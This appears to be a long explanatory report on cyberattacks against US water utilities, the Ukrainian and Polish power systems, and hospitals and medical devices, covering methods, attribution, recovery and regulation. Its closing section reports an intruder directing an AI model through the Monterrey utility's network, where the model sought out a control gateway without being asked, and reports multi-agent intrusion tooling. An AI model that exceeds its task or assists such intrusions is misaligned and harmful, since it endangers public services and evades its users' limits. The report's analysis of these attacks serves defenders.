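Integrators have good reason to reuse a working station's design in the next town, since this saves engineering time and makes maintenance easier, but the copies share the original's weaknesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that contractors for many small and medium-sized utilities leave default credentials or weak passwords in place. An attacker who has found a way into one station can use the same method on others with the same design, and can find their addresses by scanning the internet.

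It is not known whether the Minnesota utilities that were attacked shared an integrator. No agency has named a company or linked the attacks to one integrator's customers. A regional integrator with a standard design would explain why 36 of the 51 attacks in the CSIS tally were in Minnesota. But the same Rockwell equipment is common across the country, and Minnesota was the first state to report, so its officials may have found cases that others missed.

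Even well-run utilities may not know they have such a connection. CISA (2026) warned that the attackers were targeting utilities of all sizes and told even those with mature security to check for unrecorded modems.

Shared integrators could also slow recovery. WaterISAC advises each utility to keep its own secure copy of its PLC programs so that the integrator does not have the only one. If thirty towns lose their controllers on the same weekend and all rely on one contractor for backups, most will have to wait. Sharing an integrator could also help defenders, because an integrator that has been warned can correct a bad design at every site that uses it. For this reason, the FBI and its partners ask utilities to contact their service providers, and note that some providers may not know about the attacks.

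### What manual operation saved

CSIS credits manual overrides and backup water capacity with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination. This is slightly overstated, since the FBI and EPA recorded flooding, but it fits what happened in Braham. The water in the tank gave workers time, and they could run the pump without the system the attackers had disabled. EPA and CISA (2024) report that water systems had also relied on manual operation after the earlier intrusions by pro-Russia activists.

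Manual operation burdens staff even after the outage ends. University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) describes Braham about a week after the attack. The city had disconnected the plant from the internet, and its two-person public works department was running it by hand. They could not change the treatment process without going to the plant. A utility can manage one small plant this way, but a utility with dozens of unstaffed stations may not have enough people to visit them all. The FBI and EPA therefore tell utilities to practise manual operation and to test their standby systems before they need them.

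A few operators had avoided remote connections altogether. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the utilities director had refused for years to connect the control system to the outside world, and the city was largely unaffected by the July attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

### Who was responsible, and whether they used AI

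The US government has formally blamed Iranian-affiliated attackers for the Unitronics attacks and for the campaign that began in March 2026. As of mid-November, it had not publicly blamed them for the July attacks. The FBI and EPA refer only to "malicious cyber actors", and CISA's August guidance did not discuss who they were, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

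Officials seem more certain in private. On 10 August, the Philadelphia Inquirer cited two people familiar with the matter who said US intelligence agencies were confident the IRGC was responsible but still disagreed about which of its groups carried out the attacks. One of the two people said officials might be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who on 31 July had rejected the idea of Iranian involvement and blamed Minnesota's government. The state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed Iran.

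McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no known Iranian group had claimed responsibility. The CSIS commentary states that CyberAv3ngers did, but such a claim is weak evidence because, as the commentary also notes, Iranian groups publicise and exaggerate their attacks.

The technical evidence linking the July attacks to Iran is also limited. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* finds that the methods in the April advisory resemble those of November 2023, and the July attackers also got in through exposed, poorly protected controllers. But almost anyone could use a method this simple. The July attackers also hit different Rockwell models and mostly changed addresses and passwords, whereas the earlier campaign stole and edited programs. The wartime timing and the lack of a ransom demand are stronger evidence of Iranian involvement than the technique.

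Officials had revealed little more by November. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* describes written testimony in which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian government actors and pro-Iran criminals had been targeting US networks since February, with growing interest in sectors including water. The article mentions no finding specific to the July attacks. On 14 November NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* still described those attacks as suspected Iranian work.

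No agency has reported that AI played a part in any of these three episodes. The closest report, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) by NSA, CISA and other agencies, concerns separate activity. It warned on 19 August 2026 that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers. Water was one of the six sectors they targeted most. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring software and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies think the attackers are mainly studying their targets and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption. They do not connect this activity to the July lockouts, which involved Rockwell equipment.

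Michael Garcia, a former CISA official quoted by CyberScoop, called the advisory the first he had seen from CISA to report the use of AI scripts against OT. People used a model to write their tools, and the agencies do not describe an AI agent choosing targets or acting by itself. They do judge that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. That would make little difference to lockouts like those in July, which required little expertise. It would matter more for attacks that alter a controller's program, because the attacker has to understand the program.

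### Why few rules bind water utilities

The attacks depended on weaknesses that are cheap to fix, such as missing passwords and modems without a gateway. Federal rules require electricity companies and pipeline operators to take cybersecurity measures, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees water, has much less power to impose such requirements. The Government Accountability Office testified in May 2026 that the EPA had identified "significant limitations in its authority" under the drinking water and clean water laws, as quoted in RedState's *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026). America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, but it sets no minimum protections, and a town the size of Braham falls below the threshold.

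In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further, issuing a memorandum that told states to look at cybersecurity during their periodic inspections of water systems, called sanitary surveys, and to have weaknesses corrected. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its authority, had not allowed public comment and was imposing costs on small towns. Water industry groups also sued. A federal appeals court halted the memorandum, and the EPA withdrew it before the court decided the case. The accompanying guidance, EPA (2023), remains in a revised version, but it opens with a disclaimer that it imposes no legally binding requirements.

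Some experts think the memorandum might have spared utilities such as the one in western Arkansas that attackers hit in July 2026. Gus Serino, a control-systems consultant who used to work for a Massachusetts water authority, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fixing these systems does not take much effort or money and would remove most of the easy targets. That is plausible when the problem is a missing password, but an inspection would be less likely to find a modem that an integrator installed and the utility never listed.

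Indiana, Maryland and New York recently passed laws requiring cybersecurity risk assessments for water systems, and authorities knew of no attacks in those states from the July wave. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the laws help, because they are new, most states without such a law also had no publicly confirmed attack, and nobody has compared how much exposed equipment these states had beforehand.

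Braham's mayor, Nate George, objects to unfunded mandates. The EPA replies that security improvements are often changes in procedure and do not need expensive equipment. Both can be right, since changing a password is free but someone on the staff has to know which devices exist. Small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's report of an October 2026 conference.

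The July attacks have weakened the industry's opposition to regulation. The American Water Works Association, the largest group representing water utilities, was among those that sued in 2023. It now supports a bill by Representative Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas, that would have an independent body, overseen by the EPA, write minimum requirements. On 10 August, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the EPA explicit authority to require assessments and corrections, much as the 2023 memorandum tried to do. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, notes that Republicans and the industry had long fought such standards.

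Both bills were still proposals in August, and the main federal initiative since then, Project Watershed 250, is voluntary. The White House's National Cyber Director and the governor of Texas launched it on 31 August to offer utilities in the state free assessments, repairs and defensive tools. A voluntary programme may miss the towns that most need it. Chris Harris, who heads the Arkansas Rural Water Association, says that people in very small communities often cannot see why Iran would be interested in them. After the July attacks, his group urged its members to take exposed controllers offline, but he did not know how many had.

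## Cyberattacks on the power systems of Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the networks through office computers more than six months earlier, whereas the intruders who locked American water utilities out of their pumps connected directly to controllers on the internet. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describes this as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage. A second attack caused a shorter blackout in the Kyiv area a year later. In Poland, on 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heating plant, but no customer lost electricity or heat.

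### From an email to the circuit breakers

The attack in Ukraine hit regional distribution companies, which carry electricity from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*, trace it back to March 2015, when employees received emails that seemed to come from the energy ministry. Anyone who opened the attached document and allowed its embedded program to run installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. The intruders then spent months exploring the companies' office networks and collecting staff passwords.

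A router separated the office network from the control network, but its firewall rules were set incorrectly. The companies' remote-access connection required only a user name and password, so the intruders could log in as employees. By December they had access to operator displays at at least 17 local dispatch centres, which controlled over 50 substations. Each of the three companies used a different control program, and the intruders had learned all three.

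At 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, circuit breakers (switches that can cut a high-voltage line) began opening at the first company. Breakers at the second company followed a minute later, and those at the third at about 4 p.m. Operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. When one company disabled the administrator account the intruders were using, the intruders switched to another. Staff eventually shut down the control system and the remote connection, and one company cut off access in time to save a single substation.

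The outages lasted up to six hours and interrupted more than 130 megawatts of demand. E-ISAC counted at least 27 disconnected substations and thought the real number was probably higher, while Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* gives 30. The figure of more than 50 in some accounts refers to substations that operators could no longer control remotely. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outages were short and affected a small share of the country's consumers.

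The attackers opened the breakers manually through the companies' own control software, not with malware, so a defence that looked only for malicious programs would have missed the decisive step. This account depends heavily on testimony. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* is based on interviews with staff at six organisations, and the US team that conducted them could not examine the technical evidence itself. E-ISAC had access to malware samples and some logs, and its findings agree with the interviews. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

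### Restoring power by hand

The attackers had prepared ways to slow repairs. They corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of the converters that carried commands to the substations, and the manufacturer could not fix the devices. They also erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded call centres with automated calls. Without its displays or its customers' calls, the Kyiv-region company had trouble locating the outages.

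The breakers still worked, however. The companies took their control systems offline and sent technicians to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This restored supply within hours, but remote control took far longer to recover. When the US investigators published their findings two months after the attack, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

### Malware that operated the breakers, December 2016

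At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, a substation of Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, lost power in a cyberattack. Staff switched to manual operation and began restoring supply within 30 minutes (Slowik, 2018). The attack cut about 200 megawatts, more than the three companies lost in total in 2015, because a transmission substation feeds many smaller ones.

This time malware sent the commands. Known as Crashoverride or Industroyer, it was the first known malware to target an electric grid. It could communicate in the grid's own protocols, which, like Modbus, generally accept commands without proof of who sent them. Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* estimates that the malware did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. It also had interchangeable parts for different protocols, including some that were not needed in Kyiv.

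The software thus contained the knowledge of the process, the third step to physical harm, that attackers at the keyboard had previously supplied. This made the attack faster and easier to repeat. Lipovsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2017) judged that the malware could affect several substations at once but could not start a cascading failure, in which each overloaded line shifts its load to the next until a whole region loses power. Operators could also still counter it by running the equipment manually.

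The attackers may have intended the manual recovery to damage equipment. SecurityWeek describes a tool that exploited a known flaw in Siemens protective relays, which detect a fault on a line and cut it off before equipment burns out. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, concluded that the blackout was only a first stage. In his reading, the attackers wanted the relays disabled when staff hurried to reconnect the substation, so that a fault or overload could destroy equipment. The tool failed, so their intent remains an inference. If he is right, operators who restore power by hand also need to check that the protection works before closing the breakers.

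### The Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer attacks there, describes the attack. Each farm connects to the grid at an unstaffed substation, where a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that does much the same job as a PLC, sends data to the distribution company and relays its commands.

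At every affected substation, a combined firewall and remote-access gateway accepted logins from the internet without a second factor. Some of the gateways had also had serious software flaws for long periods. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers got into each one, because the attackers reset the gateways on the day of the attack and erased the logs. It notes that companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms.

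Much of the equipment still had its default password. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto most of the remote terminal units (RTUs), which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They erased some operator displays, disabled protective relays in two cases, and changed the settings of communication converters to make them unreachable. Some of the RTUs could have checked a digital signature before accepting new firmware, but no owner had enabled this check. Even with the check enabled, a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version could have let the attackers bypass it.

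The destruction was at least partly automatic. It went through each network in order of address and, if it failed on one device, did not continue to the rest of that segment. A more adaptable attacker, whether a person or an AI agent, would probably have moved on to the next device. One display also survived because the attackers could not guess its unusual password.

The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. They either did not try or did not succeed. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers opened the breakers before destroying the equipment needed to close them remotely, whereas in Poland they destroyed equipment without opening breakers first.

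On the same day, attackers tried to erase the data on computers at a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. Intruders had been inside the plant's network between March and July and were particularly interested in machines with "scada" in their names, but CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same attackers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines. A modified version of the erasing program also failed.

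Prime Minister Donald Tusk may have overstated the danger when he said that Poland's defences had kept the heat on for nearly 500,000 people (ASIS International, *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*). ESET, the security company whose product blocked the malware, found that the malware attacked ordinary computers and had no functions aimed at industrial equipment. Losing those computers could have hampered the plant's staff but would not by itself have stopped the boilers.

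### A turbine stopped through a private mobile network

The attackers did cause a physical effect at a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska disclosed this only in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about 7 a.m. the plant's steam turbine and process water treatment system stopped, so the plant could no longer generate heat and electricity together.

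Contractors were doing maintenance at the time of the shutdown, and the plant's managers assumed that one of them had caused it by mistake. They reported it for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and needed more than three months to work out what had happened. If the other attacks had not happened on the same day, the shutdown might have stayed on record as a contractor's error, so other unexplained faults may also have been attacks.

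The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm. Many farms use a cellular router to exchange data with the distribution company over a private mobile network, which is closed to the public internet. The distribution company required a simple serial link between its systems and the farm's RTU, which makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to attack the company. However, the company's rules did not cover the router's administration page, which the installer had connected to the farm's ordinary network.

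From the router, the attackers could contact other customers' devices on the private network, because whoever configured the network had not blocked traffic between devices. One of these devices was a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's control network. CERT Polska searched records of exposed devices and ruled out that the controller was exposed to the internet, so an internet scan would not have found it. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that reached industrial equipment through such a network, and it found the same configuration to be common in Poland.

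The attackers began scanning the private network on 18 December and stopped the turbine eleven days later, while the intruders in Ukraine in 2015 needed more than six months. The two periods are not directly comparable, because nobody knows when the attackers first entered the wind farm. The wind farm attackers also needed less knowledge, because they stopped the controllers and locked them with passwords, much as attackers did at American water utilities in July 2026. They reached the fourth step, but staff quickly reversed the effect.

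Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network. They reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the programs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long. The intruders stayed until about 10:10 and then damaged the controller they had come through. A slower recovery would have given them more time to interfere.

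### Who attacked Poland

Three investigations point towards Russia but differ on the group responsible. CERT Polska names Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET names Sandworm, which it also holds responsible for both Ukrainian blackouts. Researchers usually link Sandworm to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* names Electrum, its own label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

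CERT Polska's evidence for Static Tundra's involvement is based on the hacked servers and routers the attackers connected from. Traffic between these machines largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for the group. The attribution is weaker because nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra to a destructive attack before.

ESET attributes the attack in Poland to Sandworm with medium confidence, mainly because of the malware. The malware skipped certain folders and treated small and large files differently, as did a program that attackers used against a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025. ESET attributes that program to Sandworm with high confidence. The attackers in Poland also spread the malware through the victim's network in a way that Sandworm favours, and ESET knows of no other group that has recently used such malware in the European Union. However, Sandworm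 had usually hidden or disguised its operations in Poland, which counts against the attribution. CERT Polska examined the same malware and judged the resemblance too general to identify the attackers.

Dragos, which helped one victim respond, attributes the attack to Electrum with moderate confidence. Its published case draws mostly on the group's record of attacking power grids and skill with industrial protocols. This shows that Electrum could have carried out the attack, but it is weaker evidence that it did.

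Both groups could have taken part. ESET had seen another group break into Ukrainian targets in 2025 and pass the access to Sandworm, and it suggests that something similar may have happened in Poland. But a simple handover fits poorly with CERT Polska's findings. The machines that CERT Polska links to Static Tundra were used for the first break-in and also to launch the malware and damage a server's disks. If Static Tundra acted alone, a group known for gathering information on energy companies has turned to sabotage, and its older footholds elsewhere are more worrying.

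On the same day, the attackers used a different file-destroying script against a manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it, because one part has nonsensical comments and uses a supposedly quick method that is slower than overwriting the whole file. The script had no distinctive features that could help identify its author. Attackers who let a model write their tools may therefore leave fewer clues of the kind ESET used.

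### Many small power stations instead of a few control rooms

In 2015 the intruders in Ukraine could open breakers at dozens of substations from a few control rooms. The Polish farms shared no control room that attackers could seize, so the attackers had to break into each site. Spreading generation across separate sites can protect a grid, since each site produces little, but the protection is weaker if the same method works at all of them. Dragos calls the Polish attack the first major coordinated attack on distributed generation and gives reasons to expect more. Small sites often have the same configuration, depend on remote access and have little money for security, and many are too small to be covered by the security rules for larger power stations.

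According to Poland's national transmission operator, the attack did not affect the stability of the grid. CERT Polska adds that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the system at that time. It does not publish the farms' combined capacity or the calculation, so outsiders cannot check how large the margin was.

A rough calculation suggests that the estimate is plausible. A grid must match generation to consumption at every moment, so operators keep reserves to replace a large power station that fails without warning. Assuming each farm was producing 20 megawatts, the 30 together were producing 600, less than one large coal-fired unit. The connected grids of continental Europe hold enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, or 150 such farms. A larger loss would not necessarily black out the continent, because automatic equipment would first disconnect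 some customers to keep the rest supplied.

The speed of a power loss matters as much as its size. The Polish attacks ran through the morning and afternoon, and operators can replace power lost over several hours far more easily than power lost in a second. To exceed the reserve, attackers would have to trip many farms at almost the same time, which would require software like that used in 2016 and access prepared at each site beforehand.

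There are good reasons to doubt that the estimate would hold for another attack. It covers one winter day, when solar farms produce little. On a bright June day, the same number of sites could supply a much larger share of the country's electricity. Dragos also warns that the same kind of access could disrupt supply if attackers learned more about particular sites or reached more of them at once. CERT Polska's follow-up suggests that reaching more sites at once would be easier than it had seemed in January, because a single compromised farm gave access to a network of other customers' devices. The attackers could use one of those devices only if it had a weak password or a flaw.

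Attackers might also cause trouble without stopping any generation. When wind and sun are strong and demand is low, grid operators tell farms to reduce their output so that lines do not overload. They cannot do this if the RTUs no longer respond. They could probably disconnect a farm from their own side of the line, but they would lose its whole output when they needed only a small reduction. This would be manageable at 30 sites in December. With several hundred sites on a sunny holiday, operators would have to make many of these crude corrections in a short time.

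Manual restoration is also harder to organise across so many sites. In Ukraine, three companies sent their own technicians to substations they ran. The Polish farms' substations normally have no staff, and the attackers damaged some of the equipment beyond repair, according to Dragos, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Technicians need a replacement for each such device and a clean copy of its settings, and hundreds of owners might be asking the same few manufacturers and contractors for both at once.

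## Hospital networks and medical devices

Cyberattacks on hospitals and their suppliers have forced the postponement of thousands of appointments and operations, and one contributed to a patient's death. In the well-documented cases, the attackers disabled ordinary IT, such as laboratory systems and patient records. No attacker is publicly confirmed to have injured a patient by taking over a medical device through a network, although researchers have shown that this is possible with some devices.

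### How the equipment connects

A monitor beside a hospital bed measures a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and usually sends the readings to a central station so that one nurse can watch many patients. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, may connect to a server that supplies lists of drugs and their safe doses. X-ray, CT and MRI scanners send their images to an archive, and doctors open them on their own workstations. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, an analysis by Huq and Alves for the security company Trend Micro, describes further links from archives to patient records, cloud storage and specialists outside the hospital.

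Scanners and archives exchange medical images through a protocol called DICOM. Its designers, like those of Modbus, assumed a trusted network. The standard allows encryption and logins but requires neither, and many products come with logins switched off. Archives also make network segmentation harder, because scanners, office workstations and outside specialists all need to reach them.

Medical devices, like industrial controllers, are hard to update because the maker has to test each change and staff have to take the device out of use to install it. Many are also old. Phil Englert, who writes about medical-device security, says one bedside monitor that US agencies warned about in 2025 had been on the market since around 2005.

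### Image servers on the open internet

The most careful recent count of exposed medical systems, *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026), covers servers that store or display images. The researchers scanned the IPv4 internet three times in January 2026, trying five ports that imaging software commonly uses. Their program asked each address to open a DICOM connection without a login, then sent a harmless test message. It never requested patient records.

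Of the 6,646 addresses that answered like imaging servers, the researchers discarded 2,625, or 39%, as probable decoys or faulty replies. Another 42 refused the connection, and the remaining 3,979 accepted it without a login or encryption. Of those, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

Huq and Alves reached a similar total, 3,627 servers, from Shodan data of November and December 2025. A third of them were in the United States. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies treated possible decoys differently. About a third of Huq and Alves's servers gave no code identifying the software. Yaben and colleagues discarded 1,194 addresses for that kind of omission because a common decoy program behaves the same way, though they acknowledge that some real servers may too. Huq and Alves also found 321 copies of a program called OsiriX still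 running a version from 2009. Some of these may be decoys rather than neglected systems, because Yaben and colleagues learned of 147 decoys that imitate OsiriX.

Broader definitions produce much larger numbers, as they do for industrial equipment. In 2024 Censys counted 14,004 addresses exposing healthcare devices and applications, 36% of them image servers. Imaging Technology News' *European Cybersecurity Firm Finds 1+ Million Healthcare Devices, Systems Exposed Online* (2025) reports that the security company Modat counted more than 1.2 million exposed devices and systems. That total includes hospital management software, so it is a poor guide to how much clinical equipment outsiders can reach.

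Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several others to clinics. The rest could belong to research laboratories or vets, but they are unlikely to hold only test data. An earlier survey, which did query such servers, found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 of them.

Few owners fixed the problem. By April, about half of the services found in January had stopped responding, but the researchers attribute this mostly to temporary systems and changing addresses. They then notified software makers and national response teams. Fewer than 5% of the changes they saw between April and May reduced the risk, and most of the makers that replied were sceptical or blamed their customers. When the researchers installed six products, none required a login for DICOM connections.

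### From leaked records to injured patients

An exposed image server mainly threatens privacy. According to Yaben and colleagues, DICOM cannot control a scanner remotely, and Huq and Alves found no scanners among the exposed systems. But an intruder could upload false images or replace real ones, and a doctor who trusted them might miss a tumour or treat a healthy patient.

The available evidence suggests that people probing hospital systems are more interested in data than in tampering. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoy image servers for 324 days and recorded 15 attempts to list every patient. Twelve came from one address at an academic institution that says it performs only harmless scans. However, Shodan had identified both servers as decoys, so capable attackers may have avoided them.

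Tampering with a monitor, pump or ventilator could hurt a patient much more directly. False readings could lead a nurse to give the wrong treatment, and an altered pump could deliver the wrong dose. In April 2025, Baxter began recalling 4,174 compressors for its Life2000 ventilator after its own testing found a security flaw. The US Food and Drug Administration classified the recall as Class I, the category for products that could cause serious injury or death. The recall record, as republished by RegDataLab (2025), does not specify the flaw, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have exploited it over a network.

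Counting image servers is a poor way to estimate how many bedside devices are at risk. These devices normally sit inside the hospital's network, where an internet scan cannot find them, but an intruder who has taken over an office computer or an image server might find them.

### The Contec monitor

The CMS8000 is a bedside monitor made by Contec, a Chinese company, and sold under several names in the United States and Europe. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned that the monitor's software contained a backdoor, a hidden function that can let outsiders bypass security controls.

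CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a patient monitor that tried to contact a fixed internet address, from which it could copy files over its own software and run them. It also tried to send patient data there when it started up. Public records linked the address to a university, not to a device maker or hospital. CISA judged it very unlikely that the file-copying function was an ordinary update mechanism, because it neither checked that the files were genuine nor recorded what it had replaced. A hospital therefore could not have known what software its monitors were running. CISA saw the monitor try to reach the university but observed no exchange of data with it.

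The security company Claroty bought a monitor, read the software from its memory chip and concluded instead that the design was dangerous but probably not malicious. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that the manuals print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. If a hospital follows the instructions, the data should stay in the building. Otherwise, the monitor may try to reach the real owner of the address on the internet. Contec should have chosen an address from the ranges reserved for private networks. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was switching on.

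Claroty's account explains the university address better, since a secret channel is unlikely to appear in an instruction manual. It does not prove good faith, because someone planting a backdoor could disguise it as careless engineering. It also does not explain why the function turns on the network connection by itself, even in a version that Contec had changed to leave the connection off. CISA did not adopt Claroty's reading. In February 2025 it updated its advisory to include a flaw that Claroty had reported, and classed that flaw as a hidden function too.

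Patients face a similar danger whatever Contec intended. At a conference in 2022, Claroty took over one of these monitors, faked a patient's vital signs and then made the device unusable. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warns that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. The agency knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. It advised staff to compare the readings with the patient's condition, a check that does not depend on the monitor's software.

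Contec's intent matters more for what a hospital does next. If the company planted a backdoor, the hospital should search its network for intruders and distrust Contec's other products. If the connection came from poor design, blocking the address would remove much of the danger, and hospitals should expect similar mistakes from makers in any country. The dispute also matters legally, because the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Contec and a reseller, Epsimed, of omitting important facts about the monitor's security. A printed address weakens the idea that Contec hid the connection, but not the complaint that the monitor sent patient information to China.

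In July 2025 the FDA announced a patch that removes the monitor's networking. This blocks remote attacks, but staff can then read the monitor only at the bedside. The agency told doctors and patients not to install the patch themselves, because installation requires specialised expertise.

### When the ordinary computers stop

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, a criminal group called Qilin attacked it with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files or systems so that the attackers can demand payment. The attack slowed blood testing for hospitals. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), it delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures.

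A year later, King's College Hospital's NHS trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that the attack had contributed to the death. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* quotes the trust as listing "a long wait for a blood test result" among several contributing factors.

The attackers did this without going through the four steps to physical harm. Delaying information was enough, so they did not need to control a medical device or understand medicine. An AI agent that could break into ordinary office networks could therefore endanger patients without the process knowledge that an attack on a power grid or waterworks may require.

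Attacks in 2026 also disrupted hospital care. In February, ransomware struck the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which took all its IT systems offline as a precaution. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the center closed all 35 of its clinics and cancelled elective procedures. Emergency rooms stayed open, with doctors working on paper. *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (DysruptionHub, 2026) reports that the hospital, in Falls City, sent critical patients elsewhere while it replaced its computers and network after an attack reported in October. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Lyngaas that diversion is especially risky in rural areas, where the next hospital may be more than 100 miles away.

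Attackers can also disrupt care by attacking a company that supplies many hospitals. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after the war with Iran began, attackers erased thousands of computers and other devices belonging to Stryker, an American maker of implants and hospital equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an Iran-backed group called Handala claimed responsibility. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), its medical products remained safe, but the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients who needed personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. Stryker at first reported no sign of malware but later found a malicious file, which is a reason to treat victims' early statements with caution. The company's investigators found no evidence that the intruders had entered customers' systems.

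Hospitals can work without computers for a while, much as water utilities can run pumps by hand. A survey of 284 people who buy security for European hospitals, described in ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care*, found that 59% were confident their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its main patient records, but only 14% were confident about 72 hours. These are opinions, and only a quarter of respondents reported a full rehearsal in the past year, so hospitals may cope better or worse than they expect.

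The public record probably understates harm from tampered devices. A laboratory outage is obvious, but a false reading on one monitor could be mistaken for a faulty sensor or a sudden change in the patient, just as managers in Poland first blamed the stopped turbine on a contractor's mistake. The possibility of such errors is a reason to investigate unexplained device failures, but it is not evidence that attacks on devices have happened.

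### A duty that covers only new submissions

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which became law in December 2022, requires makers to plan for attacks on new "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To get FDA permission to sell one, a company must explain how it will find and fix flaws after the sale and provide updates. It must also list the device's software components, so that when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the maker can tell which products contain it.

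According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, these requirements do not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. A maker can therefore still sell newly built units of an older model without meeting them. The law applies if the maker changes the model enough to need a new FDA review, but not if the change is smaller. This may give some companies a reason to avoid major improvements to old products.

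The FDA can still act on older devices through warnings and recalls. In May 2025 it classed the CMS8000 recall as Class II, one level below the ventilator compressor recall. But it acted only after an outside researcher reported a flaw in the monitor, which had been on sale for about 20 years. In a letter to the FDA, Senator Cotton (2026), a Republican from Arkansas, asked the agency and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before the March 2023 cutoff. If Claroty is right about the CMS8000, a review based on country of manufacture would miss equally careless designs from elsewhere.

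Some medical software may never be submitted to the FDA. Yaben and colleagues found 85 exposed servers in medical settings that ran products without medical certification. Section 524B also does not require hospitals and laboratories to protect their own IT, so it would not have changed what Synnovis or the Mississippi hospital had to do.

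## Intruders who used AI: the Monterrey water utility and the ARTEX campaigns

The people who attacked water utilities, power grids and hospitals chose the targets themselves, even when a language model had written some of their tools. In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and told an AI model to explore it. The model identified a gateway to the control systems without being asked to look for one, but failed to get past the login. By the autumn, criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX, a freely available program that directs several AI agents at once, to carry out break-ins, and US agencies were warning of such attacks on critical infrastructure. The cases those warnings describe in any detail involve stolen data and cloud accounts, not machinery.

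### The evidence from Monterrey

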